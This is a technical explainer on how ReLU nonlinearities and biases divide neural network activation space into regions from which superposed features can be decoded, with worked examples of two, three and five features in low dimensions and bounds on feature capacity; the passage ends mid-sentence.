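# How nonlinearities and biases partition neural network activations into decodable regions

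## Activations, features and what counts as a region

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what those numbers mean in a trained network. One of its central claims is that a layer can hold information about more properties of the input than it has numbers, but that the properties then interfere with one another when a later layer or a researcher reads them. Nonlinear functions between the layers, shifted by learned constants, can set small amounts of interference to zero. This divides the space of possible lists into regions, in each of which one combination of properties is read as present.

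In the simplest kind of layer, each unit (or neuron) multiplies its inputs by learned weights, sums the results, and adds a learned constant called the bias. The layer then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each unit's sum separately. The most studied of these functions is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Without the nonlinear function, a single layer could replace a stack of layers, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

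The $m$ numbers that a layer produces for one input make up its activation vector, $h$, which we can treat as a point in $m$-dimensional space. A layer of two units gives a point on a plane. Real layers are much wider. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) studied fairly small language models, and even their vectors had 896 to 4,096 numbers.

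### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, with a value that is zero when the property is absent. Examples could be "the text is in French" or "the picture contains a dog". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tentatively narrows this to properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably give a neuron of their own. The paper also considered counting any function of the input, which would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", and counting only properties that people understand, which seemed too narrow because a protein model might represent some chemical structure that nobody has noticed yet. Nobody has a list of the true features of a trained language model, so researchers can't check a proposed region against one.

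The usual assumption about storage is the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that each feature $i$ has a feature direction $w_i$, itself a list of $m$ numbers, and that the activation vector is approximately the sum of these directions, each scaled by the value $f_i$ of its feature:

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_n w_n.$$

The best-known evidence that networks represent features linearly comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words inside a network. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Only the step from feature values to activation vector has to be linear, but the computation that identifies a sentence as French from raw text can be arbitrarily complicated.

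### More features than dimensions

If $n$ is no larger than $m$, the feature directions can all be at right angles to each other. If they are, and each has length 1, we can read a feature back by taking the dot product of $h$ with $w_i$ (multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results), which gives exactly $f_i$.

More than $m$ features cannot all have mutually perpendicular directions in an $m$-dimensional space. On a plane, for example, two arrows can be perpendicular, but a third has to lean towards or away from at least one of them. To see why this holds in general, suppose that a weighted sum of mutually perpendicular directions is zero. Taking the dot product of the sum with any one direction removes every other term, so the weight on that direction must be zero. So no direction is a combination of the others, and an $m$-dimensional space has room for at most $m$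 such directions. If the directions only have to be *almost* perpendicular, their number can grow exponentially with $m$, by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which Elhage and colleagues cite.

The price of the overlap appears in the readout. With overlapping directions the dot product becomes

$$w_i \cdot h = \|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j.$$

The term in $f_i$ is the signal. The sum over the other features is the interference, which comes from active features whose directions overlap with $w_i$. Interference can make the readout positive even when feature $i$ is absent.

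How much other features disturb a readout depends on how many are active at once, a number usually written $k$. Activity is sparse when few features are active on any one input. If a layer stores 10,000 features and each is active on one input in a thousand, about ten are active at a time, so a readout picks up about ten small disturbances instead of ten thousand.

Superposition is the storage of more features than dimensions along overlapping directions, from which the features can still be read back. In one of the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, for instance, five sparse features shared two dimensions, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Their own formal criterion concerned the directions alone, and any layer with $n$ larger than $m$ meets it automatically. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, added a condition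 on recovery. For them a set of features is in superposition if each one overlaps with at least one other and if a single decoder recovers all of them to within a chosen tolerance. A decoder is any rule that estimates feature values from an activation vector, and its score on feature $i$ is

$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } (f_i - \text{estimate})^2}{\text{variance of } f_i},$$

which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a rule no better than always guessing the average. The extra condition seems right to me-too cases aside: without it, directions crammed together so tightly that nothing could separate them would still count as storage.

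*Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "Without the extra condition, directions crammed together so tightly that nothing could separate them would still count as storage."*

Whether a feature counts as decodable can depend on the decoder. A linear readout computes a fixed weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, while other decoders apply a ReLU to that sum or search for the sparsest set of features that fits the activations. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) sort the theory by decoder for this reason, and warn that a poor score from a linear readout does not show that a feature is missing.

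The evidence for superposition in language models is still indirect. According to Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, it comes mainly from the success of sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild activations from a small number of active units chosen from a large set.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) shows a neuron in an image classifier that seems to respond to both dog noses and metal poles. Superposition would produce such neurons, but so would a more mundane cause.

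Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored along the two neuron axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now changes with both features, but the dot product of the directions is still zero, so the features don't interfere, and rotating back restores the original arrangement. Superposition depends on the overlaps between feature directions, which rotation doesn't change, so the number of neurons that respond to more than one feature is weak evidence for it.

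There is some reason to expect features to line up with neurons, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately and so distinguishes the coordinate axes from other directions. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. The residual stream of a transformer (the running vector to which each layer adds its result) has no such function acting on its coordinates, so there is no particular reason to expect its axes to be meaningful.

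### What one ReLU unit does to the space

A single unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$ outputs $\text{ReLU}(w \cdot h + b)$. The points where $w \cdot h + b = 0$ form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in more. The boundary is perpendicular to $w$, so its nearest point to the origin lies along $w$, at a distance of $|b|/\|w\|$.

Take $w = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $b = -10$. The boundary lies at distance 2 from the origin and passes through (2, 1), since 6 + 4 − 10 = 0. The sum is −6 at (0, 1) and −10 at the origin. The output is zero at both points, so it cannot distinguish them. At (3, 4) the output is 15, and on this side each step of length 1 directly away from the boundary adds 5. The unit therefore divides the space into a half-space where its output is always zero and one where its output grows with distance from the boundary.

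Changing the bias shifts the boundary without changing its orientation, which depends only on the weights. With $b = -15$, the boundary moves to distance 3 from the origin. With $b = 0$, it passes through the origin. With $b = 5$, it lies on the opposite side of the origin, so the unit is on even when every activation is zero.

For a unit that reads out a feature, a negative bias works as a threshold. Suppose $w_i$ has length 1, the interference stays below 0.2, and the bias is −0.3. An absent feature then gives exactly zero. A feature with value 1 gives about 0.7, so the bias that removes the interference also weakens the signal. According to Prieto and colleagues, sparse, weakly correlated features require a bias negative enough that the ReLU output from interference alone averages close to zero. They also found that when features are correlated, the network does more than filter out interference.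 "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together, so overlap between their directions can help the network reconstruct both.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) prove in *Projecting Assumptions* that the boundaries of a ReLU layer without biases cut the space into unbounded pyramids with their tips at the origin. Doubling or halving an activation vector therefore never changes which units are on, so a weak feature switches on the same units as a strong one, with no threshold to separate them. Biases can shift the boundaries away from the origin, which lets the regions sit anywhere in the space.

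### Linear, decoding and stable regions

The word "region" has several meanings in this literature, and an argument about one kind of region can fail for another.

A linear region, also called a polytope, is a set of points at which the same ReLU units are on. For example, a layer with two units, $\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(y - 1)$, divides the $(x, y)$ plane into four regions along the lines $x = 1$ and $y = 1$. In the region where $x$ is above 1 and $y$ is not, the output is $(x - 1, 0)$, a linear function plus a constant. Adding units adds boundaries, and in deeper networks the boundaries of later layers bend where they cross those of earlier layers.

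A decoding region is a set of activation vectors that a given decoder maps to the same set of active features. In the same example, let $x$ be the reading for "French" and $y$ the reading for "question". The decoder classifies the point (3, 0.4) as French and not a question, because it treats the 0.4 as interference. Lowering the threshold on $y$ to 0.3 moves the boundary between regions, so the same point decodes as a French question.

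A stable region is a set of activation vectors within which the model's later output hardly changes. Janiak and colleagues took two prompts, "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very", and moved the activation vector in small steps from the first prompt's value to the second's. The output barely changed at the start, jumped, and then barely changed again, which suggests two stable regions with a sharp boundary between them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the same phenomenon activation plateaus. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) describes closely related structure as attracting basins.

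In a single ReLU readout layer, linear regions and decoding regions are the same. Hindupur and colleagues show that each linear region corresponds to one set of active units, and if each unit stands for one feature, that set is also the list of decoded features. The region for a single feature is larger than the region for a full set of features. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the points that turn on one unit, which fill a half-space, from the points that share a complete on/off pattern, which may fill only a small part of that half-space.

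The three kinds of region can differ in a deep network. Linear regions depend on every unit in the later layers, decoding regions depend on the researcher's choice of decoder, and stable regions depend on how much change in the output counts as "hardly any". When Janiak and colleagues moved between two prompts, they typically crossed one stable boundary, while hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer alone switched sign. A stable region can evidently contain many linear ones. A decoding boundary also doesn't have to match a stable one, since a decoder may detect a change in a feature that doesn't affect the next word.

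### Smooth and gated functions

Only ReLU and its close variants produce regions with exactly flat sides, and most current language models use other activation functions. GELU, a smooth alternative, multiplies its input $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) describes it as a smoothed ReLU, curved at every point. Its output is about −0.16 at −1 and about −0.004 at −3, so unlike ReLU, it isn't zero for all negative inputs.

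Gated units have since largely replaced both ReLU and GELU. *Prox* (2026) reports that SwiGLU is the most widely adopted and lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use it. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2. SwiGLU computes two weighted sums of the same activation vector, passes one of them (the gate) through the smooth function $x/(1 + e^{-x})$, and multiplies the result by the other. The Nemotron-3 architecture, which *Training nGPT* (2026) adopts for its main experiments, is an exception. It uses a squared ReLU, which still outputs exactly zero for all negative inputs.

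SwiGLU is smooth, unlike ReLU, and it also multiplies two sums together, so its output would curve within a region even if the gate switched cleanly on and off. The transformer version in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) also omits the bias terms, so the boundary of every gate passes through the origin. A threshold can still arise if all the activation vectors share a constant component, because the dot product of that component with the gate's weights acts as a bias. This bias isn't stored as a separate parameter.

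Flat-sided regions still approximately describe networks with smooth activation functions. In *From Hard to Soft*, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) treat ReLU as assigning each point entirely to one region and functions such as the sigmoid as assigning it partly to several, with a continuous range between the two. How good the approximation is depends on where the activations fall. At an input of −1, the SwiGLU gate function outputs −0.27, which is too far from zero to count as off, but at −6 it outputs −0.015, which is close enough for most purposes.

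## A worked case: two, three and five features in too few dimensions

With ReLU itself the boundaries between regions are exact, and in one or two dimensions a pencil is enough to find them. The decoder in what follows comes from the small networks of Elhage and colleagues. It uses each feature's direction twice, once to store the feature and once to read it back:

$$\hat f_i = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + b).$$

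Here $\hat f_i$ is the estimate of feature $i$'s value, and "readout" means the dot product $w_i \cdot h$ before adding the bias and applying the ReLU. Feature values are zero or positive. Every feature has the same bias because the features are interchangeable in these examples.

### Two features on a line

The activation of a one-dimensional layer is a single number, $h$. If feature 1 has direction $+1$ and feature 2 has direction $-1$, then $h = f_1 - f_2$. With no bias, the estimates are $\text{ReLU}(h)$ for feature 1 and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ for feature 2.

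If only feature 1 is active, with value 0.8, then $h = 0.8$ and the estimates are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. Without the ReLU, the estimate for feature 2 would have been −0.8. If both features have value 1, they cancel, so $h = 0$ and both estimates are 0. The empty input also gives $h = 0$, so the two inputs collide and no decoder could tell them apart. If both features are active at different strengths, only the stronger one gets a nonzero estimate, and that estimate is too low. For example, values of 0.9 and 0.4 give estimates of 0.5 and 0.

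How much this costs depends on how often the two features occur together. Shi and colleagues work out the case in which each feature is either 0 or 1 and is 1 with probability $p$, independently of the other. The estimate of a feature is wrong only when both are active, which happens with probability $p^2$, and it is then off by 1. The average squared error is therefore $p^2$. The variance of the feature is $p(1-p)$, so

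$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This value is 0.947 for features active on one input in twenty ($p = 0.05$) and 0.990 for features active on one in a hundred ($p = 0.01$). It falls to zero at $p = 0.5$.

No linear readout comes close to this. The best one for feature 1 is $p + h/2$. With $p = 0.05$, it gives 0.55 when only feature 1 is active, 0.05 when neither is active, and −0.45 when only feature 2 is active. Half of the variance of $h$ comes from feature 2, and a fixed weight can't separate it from the half that comes from feature 1. The readout's $R^2$ is therefore 1/2 for every $p$, so making the features sparser doesn't raise it.

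Summed over both features, the linear readout's error is $p(1-p)$, the same as from storing feature 1 perfectly, discarding feature 2 and always guessing its average. So with a linear decoder, storing the second feature doesn't reduce the total error. The ReLU decoder's total error is $2p^2$, which is smaller whenever $p$ is below 1/3. Prieto and colleagues call this non-linear superposition, meaning that some decoder recovers the features to the chosen tolerance but no linear decoder does.

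The bias matters on the line even though there is no positive interference to remove. With $b = 0$, both estimates are zero only at $h = 0$, so even slight noise registers as a feature. With $b = -0.1$, both estimates are zero for every $h$ between −0.1 and 0.1. With $b = +0.1$, both features are decoded as on throughout that interval. Two boundaries cut a line into at most three pieces, but two features have four combinations, so one combination has no region of its own. The empty input and the full input both land in the middle piece. The sign of the bias determines which of them the decoder gets right, and the empty input is more common when $p$ is below one half.

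### Three features in a plane

Three directions of length 1 in a plane, spaced 120 degrees apart, have pairwise dot products of −1/2. A single active feature with value $t > 0$ therefore produces readouts of $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. The ReLU sets the two negative readouts to zero, so the decoder recovers the feature exactly at any strength, again with no bias.

When two features have the value 1, each lowers the other's decoded value by 0.5, so the decoder identifies the right pair but gives each a value of 0.5. When all three have the value 1, their arrows sum to zero, so $h = 0$, just as it is when no feature is active. Shi and colleagues point out that the error from this collision has no upper limit, because all three features could have the value 100 and $h$ would still be zero. Adding the same amount to all three values never changes $h$, so (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) map to the same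 point in the plane.

The three boundaries pass through the origin and cut the plane into six sectors, which alternate between having one feature on and having two on. *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* (Grivas, Vergari and Lopez, 2023) uses this case to introduce its study of classifiers with more labels than dimensions. Only six of the eight on/off combinations of three labels are available, however the boundaries are turned. A bias raises the number to seven. A negative bias adds a small triangle around the origin where no feature is on, but all three features still can't be on together, because their readouts always sum to zero and so can't all exceed a positive threshold.

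Four features also fit without positive interference if their directions point to the corners of a square, because each direction is then opposite one other and perpendicular to the remaining two. With five directions in 360 degrees, at least one pair of neighbours is at most 72 degrees apart. Their dot product is positive, and ReLU does not remove the resulting interference.

### Five features without a bias

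The most even arrangement is a regular pentagon, with directions of length 1 spaced 72 degrees apart. If the features are numbered 1 to 5 around the circle, the overlap is $\cos 72° = 0.309$ between neighbours, such as 1 and 2, and $\cos 144° = -0.809$ between features two steps apart, such as 1 and 3.

With $b = 0$, a feature is on when $h$ points within 90 degrees of its direction. If $h$ points along $w_1$, it is within 90 degrees of $w_5$, $w_1$ and $w_2$, so three features are on. If $h$ points midway between $w_1$ and $w_2$, it is 36 degrees from each of them and 108 degrees from the next feature on either side, so two are on. These two patterns alternate around the circle in 36-degree sectors, which makes ten regions, five with three adjacent features on and five with two.

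No region reports one feature alone, and only the origin itself reports none. When feature 1 is active by itself at value 1, the estimates are 1 for feature 1 and 0.309 for each of features 2 and 5. A weaker feature only shrinks all three numbers in proportion. Turning the directions would not produce more regions either. Grivas and colleagues quote a formula of Cover's from 1965, by which $n$ boundaries through the origin of an $m$-dimensional space, in general position, make

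$$2\left[\binom{n-1}{0} + \binom{n-1}{1} + \dots + \binom{n-1}{m-1}\right]$$

regions. For five boundaries in a plane this is 2 × (1 + 4) = 10, whatever their angles.

### Five features with a bias

Setting $b = -0.309$, the neighbour overlap with its sign reversed, moves each boundary 0.309 away from the origin in the direction of its own feature. The five lines, which previously met at one point, now form a five-pointed star and extend past its tips.

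To count the regions, draw the lines one at a time. The first line cuts the plane in two. The second crosses one earlier line and adds two regions, the third crosses two lines and adds three, and so on, which gives 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 16. The sixteen are:

- the small pentagon at the centre of the star, where no feature is on;
- the five triangular points of the star, each with one feature on;
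- the five open areas between neighbouring points, each with two adjacent features on;
- the five wedges beyond the tips, each with three adjacent features on.

Any negative bias produces the same sixteen regions, because changing its size only scales the star. A bias of −0.309 puts the star's tips at distance 1 from the origin, where a single feature of value 1 lands.

Suppose that only feature 1 is active and its value rises from zero. Up to 0.309, $h$ is inside the central pentagon and the decoder outputs zero for every feature. Above 0.309, $h$ enters feature 1's point of the star, where the estimate is the true value minus 0.309. At value 1, the estimate is 0.691 and $h$ is at the tip of the point. Beyond the tip, the decoder also gives nonzero estimates for the neighbouring features, 2 and 5. At value 1.5, the estimate is 1.191 for feature 1 and 0.155 for each neighbour.

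A full-strength feature lands at the tip of its region, where the region has no width, so a little noise can switch on a neighbour, although only at a value close to zero. Grivas and colleagues measure how robust a region is by the largest ball that fits inside it. For a star point, that ball has a radius of 0.16 and is centred where a feature of value 0.47 would land, so the decoder tolerates noise best when a feature has middling strength.

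Next, let features 1 and 2 both have value 1. Feature 1 receives 0.309 of interference from feature 2, and the bias takes 0.309 away:

$$1 + 0.309 - 0.309 = 1.$$

The same holds for feature 2, and the other three estimates are zero, so the decoder recovers this pair perfectly. It does better with the pair than with either feature alone. A strong neighbour can also make a weak feature recoverable. A feature of value 0.2 is below the threshold on its own, so its estimate is zero, but next to a neighbour of value 1 its estimate is exactly 0.2. This is a small example of the helpful overlap that Prieto and colleagues found between correlated features.

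Features 1 and 3 are a different matter. If both have value 1, then for each of them

$$1 - 0.809 - 0.309 = -0.118,$$

and the ReLU turns this into zero. Feature 2, which is absent, receives 0.309 from both sides and comes out at 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 0.309. The decoder misses both active features and reports the one between them. It has some excuse, because $w_1 + w_3$ is equal to 0.618 times $w_2$. The activation vector is precisely the one that feature 2 would produce alone at value 0.618.

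### False reports against shrinkage

In the pentagon the bias creates the "none" region and the one-feature regions, at the price of a detection floor and shrunken values.

Lowering the value at which a feature registers also lowers the value at which its neighbours come on. If a single feature registers only at values of $t$ or more, its neighbours come on at $t/0.309$, or about $3.2t$, so in the pentagon a feature registers alone only over a roughly threefold range of values. Keeping the neighbours off for every value up to 1 means losing everything below 0.309. A bias of −0.1 would lower that floor to 0.1, but the neighbours would then come on at 0.32.

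Longer directions can undo the shrinkage, but only at one value. If all directions have length $L$, every dot product grows by a factor of $L^2$, and a feature of value $f$ active alone gets the estimate $L^2 f + b$. With $L^2 = 1.447$ and $b = -0.447$, a feature of value 1 gets an estimate of 1 and its neighbours stay at zero. But a feature of value 0.5 gets only 0.276, and the adjacent pair, which was perfect before, now gets 1.447 each. The floor is still 0.309, because $L^2$ and the bias have grown by the same factor.

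Whether this distortion matters depends on what a feature's value means. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) requires recovering only the set of active features. For that purpose, a small negative bias sets the inactive readouts to zero, and a small rescaling brings the active ones back close to 1. This is nearly all that yes-or-no features need. For features with meaningful strengths, such as how angry a message is, distorting values other than 0 and 1 is a real loss.

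The best compromise for graded values allows some false reports. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) derived an exact formula for the squared error when one feature is active at a time and its value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Their solution for the pentagon has directions of length 1.170 and a bias of −0.282, so a lone feature with value $f$ is estimated as $1.37f - 0.282$, which is correct only at $f = 0.763$. The feature registers when $f$ is above 0.206, and its two neighbours also register when $f$ is above 0.667, so a third of all single-feature inputs produce two false reports. At $f = 1$, the estimate is 1.088 and each false report is 0.141.

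Putting other settings into the same formula shows why. The error, summed over the five estimates, is:

| Arrangement | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Pentagon, length 1, no bias | 0.064 |
| Pentagon, length 1, bias −0.309 | 0.076 |
| Pentagon, length 1, bias −0.1 | 0.029 |
| Square for four features, the fifth always estimated as zero | 0.067 |
| Pentagon, length 1.170, bias −0.282 | 0.016 |

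The star in the second row has a higher error than using no bias or dropping a feature, because subtracting 0.309 from every large value adds more squared error than a few small false reports do. A milder bias of −0.1 more than halves the error without changing the directions' lengths, and lengthening the directions as well reduces it further. Both settings allow some false reports in return for a lower floor. Anyone who listed every feature with a nonzero estimate in such a network would quite often include wrong ones, though their estimates would all be small.

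Part of the trouble is specific to ReLU. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that a ReLU's threshold determines both whether the unit is on and the zero point from which its value is measured. A jump function separates these roles by outputting zero below the threshold and the full readout above it. In the pentagon, a jump at 0.309 would recover every single feature between 0.309 and 1 exactly. Smaller values would still be lost, and two adjacent features that both equal 1 would now each come out at 1.309, because the decoder no longer subtracts the 0.309 that offset their interference.

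### Thirty-two combinations and sixteen regions

Five features have $2^5 = 32$ on/off combinations. With sixteen regions the decoder can report at most half of them. Returning to directions of length 1 and a bias of −0.309, here is what happens to every combination when the active features all have value 1:

| Active features | Number of combinations | Features reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | None |
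| One | 5 | That one, at 0.691 |
| Two adjacent | 5 | Both, at 1.000 |
| Two non-adjacent | 5 | Only the one between them, at 0.309 |
| Three in a row | 5 | All three, at 0.191, 1.309 and 0.191 |
| Two adjacent and the one opposite | 5 | Only the adjacent two, at 0.191 |
| Four | 5 | Only the two farthest from the absent one, at 0.500 |
| Five | 1 | None |

The decoder returns the right set of active features for sixteen combinations, one for each region, and a wrong set for the other sixteen. Its error rate depends on how often each combination occurs. *Alternative Models of Superposition* (Roe and Goldstein) reports that when each feature is active on 5% of inputs, about 20% of inputs have exactly one active feature and about 2% have more than one. The rest have none. The decoder gets about half of that 2% wrong, which gives an error rate of 1.1% over all inputs. With the same geometry,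 the error rate is 13% if each feature is active on 20% of inputs, and 50% if each is active on half of them.

Errors also depend on which features are adjacent. Adjacent pairs are always decoded correctly and non-adjacent pairs always fail, so placing features that often occur together next to each other would reduce errors below these figures, which assume that features occur independently.

A different bias cannot recover the non-adjacent pairs without causing false reports. Changing a bias moves the threshold but does not change the order of the readouts. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) states that a threshold can therefore avoid both misses and false reports only if every readout of the feature when absent is lower than every readout when present. The pentagon violates this condition. When features 1 and 3 are active, the readout for feature 1 is 1 − 0.809 = 0.191. When features 2 and 5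 are active and feature 1 is absent, its readout is 0.309 + 0.309 = 0.618. Any threshold low enough to detect feature 1 in the first case also falsely reports it in the second.

A decoder designed for features that only take the values 0 and 1 could do much better than the ReLU readout. The 32 combinations of such features land on 31 different points of the plane, with only all five features and none sharing a point. A lookup table with 31 entries would get every other combination right. The activation vector then identifies the pair 1 and 3, but the ReLU readout fails to recover it. If features can take graded values, the same vector could equally well mean feature 2 at 0.618, and no lookup table could distinguish the two. Most of the sixteen failures are therefore decoder failures if the features are binary, but can be genuine collisions if they are graded.

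Roe and Goldstein colour each point of the pentagon's plane according to which feature has the highest output. Applying this rule to the readouts gives five equal sectors, with no detection floor and no false neighbours. The rule correctly identifies a lone feature at any strength, but it can't indicate that two features are active, or none. They remark that the ReLU doesn't help to find the largest feature and mainly makes interference less harmful, which fits the calculations above.

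By Cover's formula, five boundaries through the origin make 22 regions in three dimensions, and giving all 32 combinations a region takes five dimensions. Trained classifiers can also lack regions for some combinations. Grivas and colleagues trained a classifier to assign 8,921 medical codes from a 50-dimensional layer and found a combination of just seven codes that it could not output for any input.

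If features never occur together, however, the plane can hold any number of them. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) notes that, given unlimited numerical precision, this same ReLU decoder can store any number of such features as the corners of a polygon, provided they all have equal strength. With 100 features, neighbouring directions are 3.6 degrees apart and overlap by 0.998. A bias that removes this much interference leaves only 0.002 of the signal. Bringing the estimate back to 1 requires directions about 22.5 times longer and a bias of about −506. The decoder would then output zero for a feature at 99% of its proper strength.

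## How many features can be read back: the mathematical results

A hundred features fit in a plane only if no two are ever active together. The conditions are much less strict in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, because even randomly chosen directions are nearly orthogonal.

### Random directions

Suppose the $n$ feature vectors have length 1 and point in independent, uniformly random directions. The squares of each vector's $m$ coordinates sum to 1, so each square averages $1/m$. If we rotate the axes so that one of two vectors lies along the first axis, their dot product is the other vector's first coordinate, which has average zero and variance $1/m$. In 1,000 dimensions, the dot product is typically about 0.03 in size.

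If $k$ features are active, each with value 1, the readout of an inactive feature is a sum of $k$ such dot products. Their variances add, so the interference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k/m}$. For $m = 1000$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $k = 10$, this is 0.1. An active feature reads as 1 plus interference from the other nine, which has a standard deviation of 0.095.

Each readout is close to right, with an average squared error of about 0.01, but there are 10,000 of them, so the total squared error is about 100. The signal energy, meaning the sum of the squared feature values, is only 10. A decoder that ignored the activation vector and always output zero would therefore have a total error of 10, a tenth of the plain linear readout's error. Nearly all of the linear readout's error comes from the 9,990 absent features.

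A ReLU without a bias removes the negative interference, which halves the error to about 50. With a bias of $b = -0.5$, an absent feature produces a nonzero output only if its interference exceeds five standard deviations. For normally distributed interference, the probability of this is $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, so 9,990 absent features produce about 0.003 false positives per input, or one in every 350 inputs. The bias also halves the active values. Doubling the output corrects this and leaves a total squared error of about 0.36.

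This result depends heavily on the threshold and on $k$:

| Active features | Threshold | Expected false reports | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.003 | below 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 13 | below 0.001 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 62 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

At a threshold of 0.3, which is three standard deviations, most of the features the decoder reports are absent. The same happens at a threshold of 0.5 with 40 active features, where the standard deviation is 0.2. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes most of those false reports but makes the decoder miss some active features.

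The standard deviations and the linear error follow only from the random directions and the values of 1. The counts in the table also rely on approximating the interference as normally distributed. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, checked this approximation with 40,000 simulated trials for each of many combinations of width, feature count and $k$. The predicted failure rate approached the simulated one as failures became rare, which is the case that matters here.

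The assumption that every active value is 1 matters more. Interference grows with the values that cause it, so a single active feature of value 10 would give every other readout a standard deviation of 0.32. At a threshold of 0.5, that feature would cause about 570 false reports. With ten features active, the decoder would usually miss one whose value was 0.4.

### How small the overlaps can be

A trained network could choose better directions than random ones, but there is a limit to how much better. Put all the dot products $w_i \cdot w_j$ into an $n \times n$ table. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues sum to $n$. At most $m$ of them are nonzero, because the directions lie in an $m$-dimensional space. The squares of $m$ numbers that sum to $n$ add up to at least $n^2/m$, and for this table the squared eigenvalues add up to the same total as the squared entries. Subtracting the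 $n$ ones on the diagonal leaves

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{n^2}{m} - n = \frac{n(n-m)}{m}.$$

There are $n(n-1)$ terms in the sum, and the largest is at least the average. This gives the Welch bound, by which some pair must overlap by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}.$$

The pentagon's total squared overlap is 7.5, the minimum possible. In the example with 10,000 features, the minimum is at least 90,000 and random directions give about 100,000, so even the best arrangement would reduce the total by only a tenth. The Welch bound on the largest overlap in this example is 0.030, close to the typical random overlap of 0.032, although the worst of the 50 million random pairs overlaps by about 0.18.

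If the features vary independently with the same variance, reading each one along its own direction gives a squared error equal to that variance times the total squared overlap. In the example the variance is about 0.001, so the error is at least 90. Shi and colleagues show that a linear readout with freely chosen weights can lower the error to the variance times $n - m$, which is 9. This readout shrinks every estimate to about a tenth of the true value, so its error is only slightly lower than the error from estimating zero for every feature.

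Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, rule out this shrinkage by requiring each readout to return its own feature at full strength. The bound of 90,000 then holds for every linear readout. They also found that random directions come within 0.05% of the bound when read with the best weights, so coming close to it doesn't show that a network has learned anything. Assigning ten features to each of 1,000 perpendicular directions meets the bound exactly, even though no decoder can tell apart the ten features that share a direction.

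Borobia and colleagues then measured 40 published sets of directions, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the weights of a language model. All 40 were further from the bound than random directions of the same number and width, by up to 20%. Autoencoders trained the same way on a randomly initialised model came within 0.7% of the bound, so the excess seems to come from what the trained model represents. However, this comparison used only one pair of models.

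None of these bounds applies to the error of a ReLU decoder. A linear readout's error includes the square of every overlap, positive or negative, on every absent feature, whereas a ReLU with a negative bias removes interference that stays below the threshold. In the example above, the bias and the ReLU lowered the error from 100 to 0.36 without changing any overlap. Similarly, three directions 120 degrees apart meet the lower bound on overlap exactly, yet the ReLU decoder still recovers any feature that is active alone without error.

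### Every combination or a typical one

The figure of 0.003 false reports is an average, and some of the roughly $3 \times 10^{33}$ ways to choose ten features out of 10,000 cause errors. For a typical feature, the ten others that overlap with it most positively would together give it a readout of about 1.06 when it is absent. The nine that overlap with it most negatively would lower its readout to about 0.04 when it is present, so no single threshold can classify both cases correctly.

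Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how wide a layer must be for a linear readout to estimate each of $n$ features to within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, for every combination of at most $k$ active features with values between −1 and 1. A width of order $k^2 \log n$ is enough. If every two feature directions overlap by less than $\varepsilon/k$, then $k$ active features add at most $\varepsilon$ of interference to any estimate, and random directions overlap this little once the layer is wide enough.

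For $k = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, all overlaps must be below 0.05. The argument needs about 14,700 dimensions to guarantee this for 10,000 features, more than if each feature had its own dimension. For a million features, it needs only about 22,100. The number of dimensions required grows slowly with the number of stored features but quickly with the number active together.

The harder half of the result is that no cleverer linear readout can do much better. Garg and colleagues prove that the width must be at least of order

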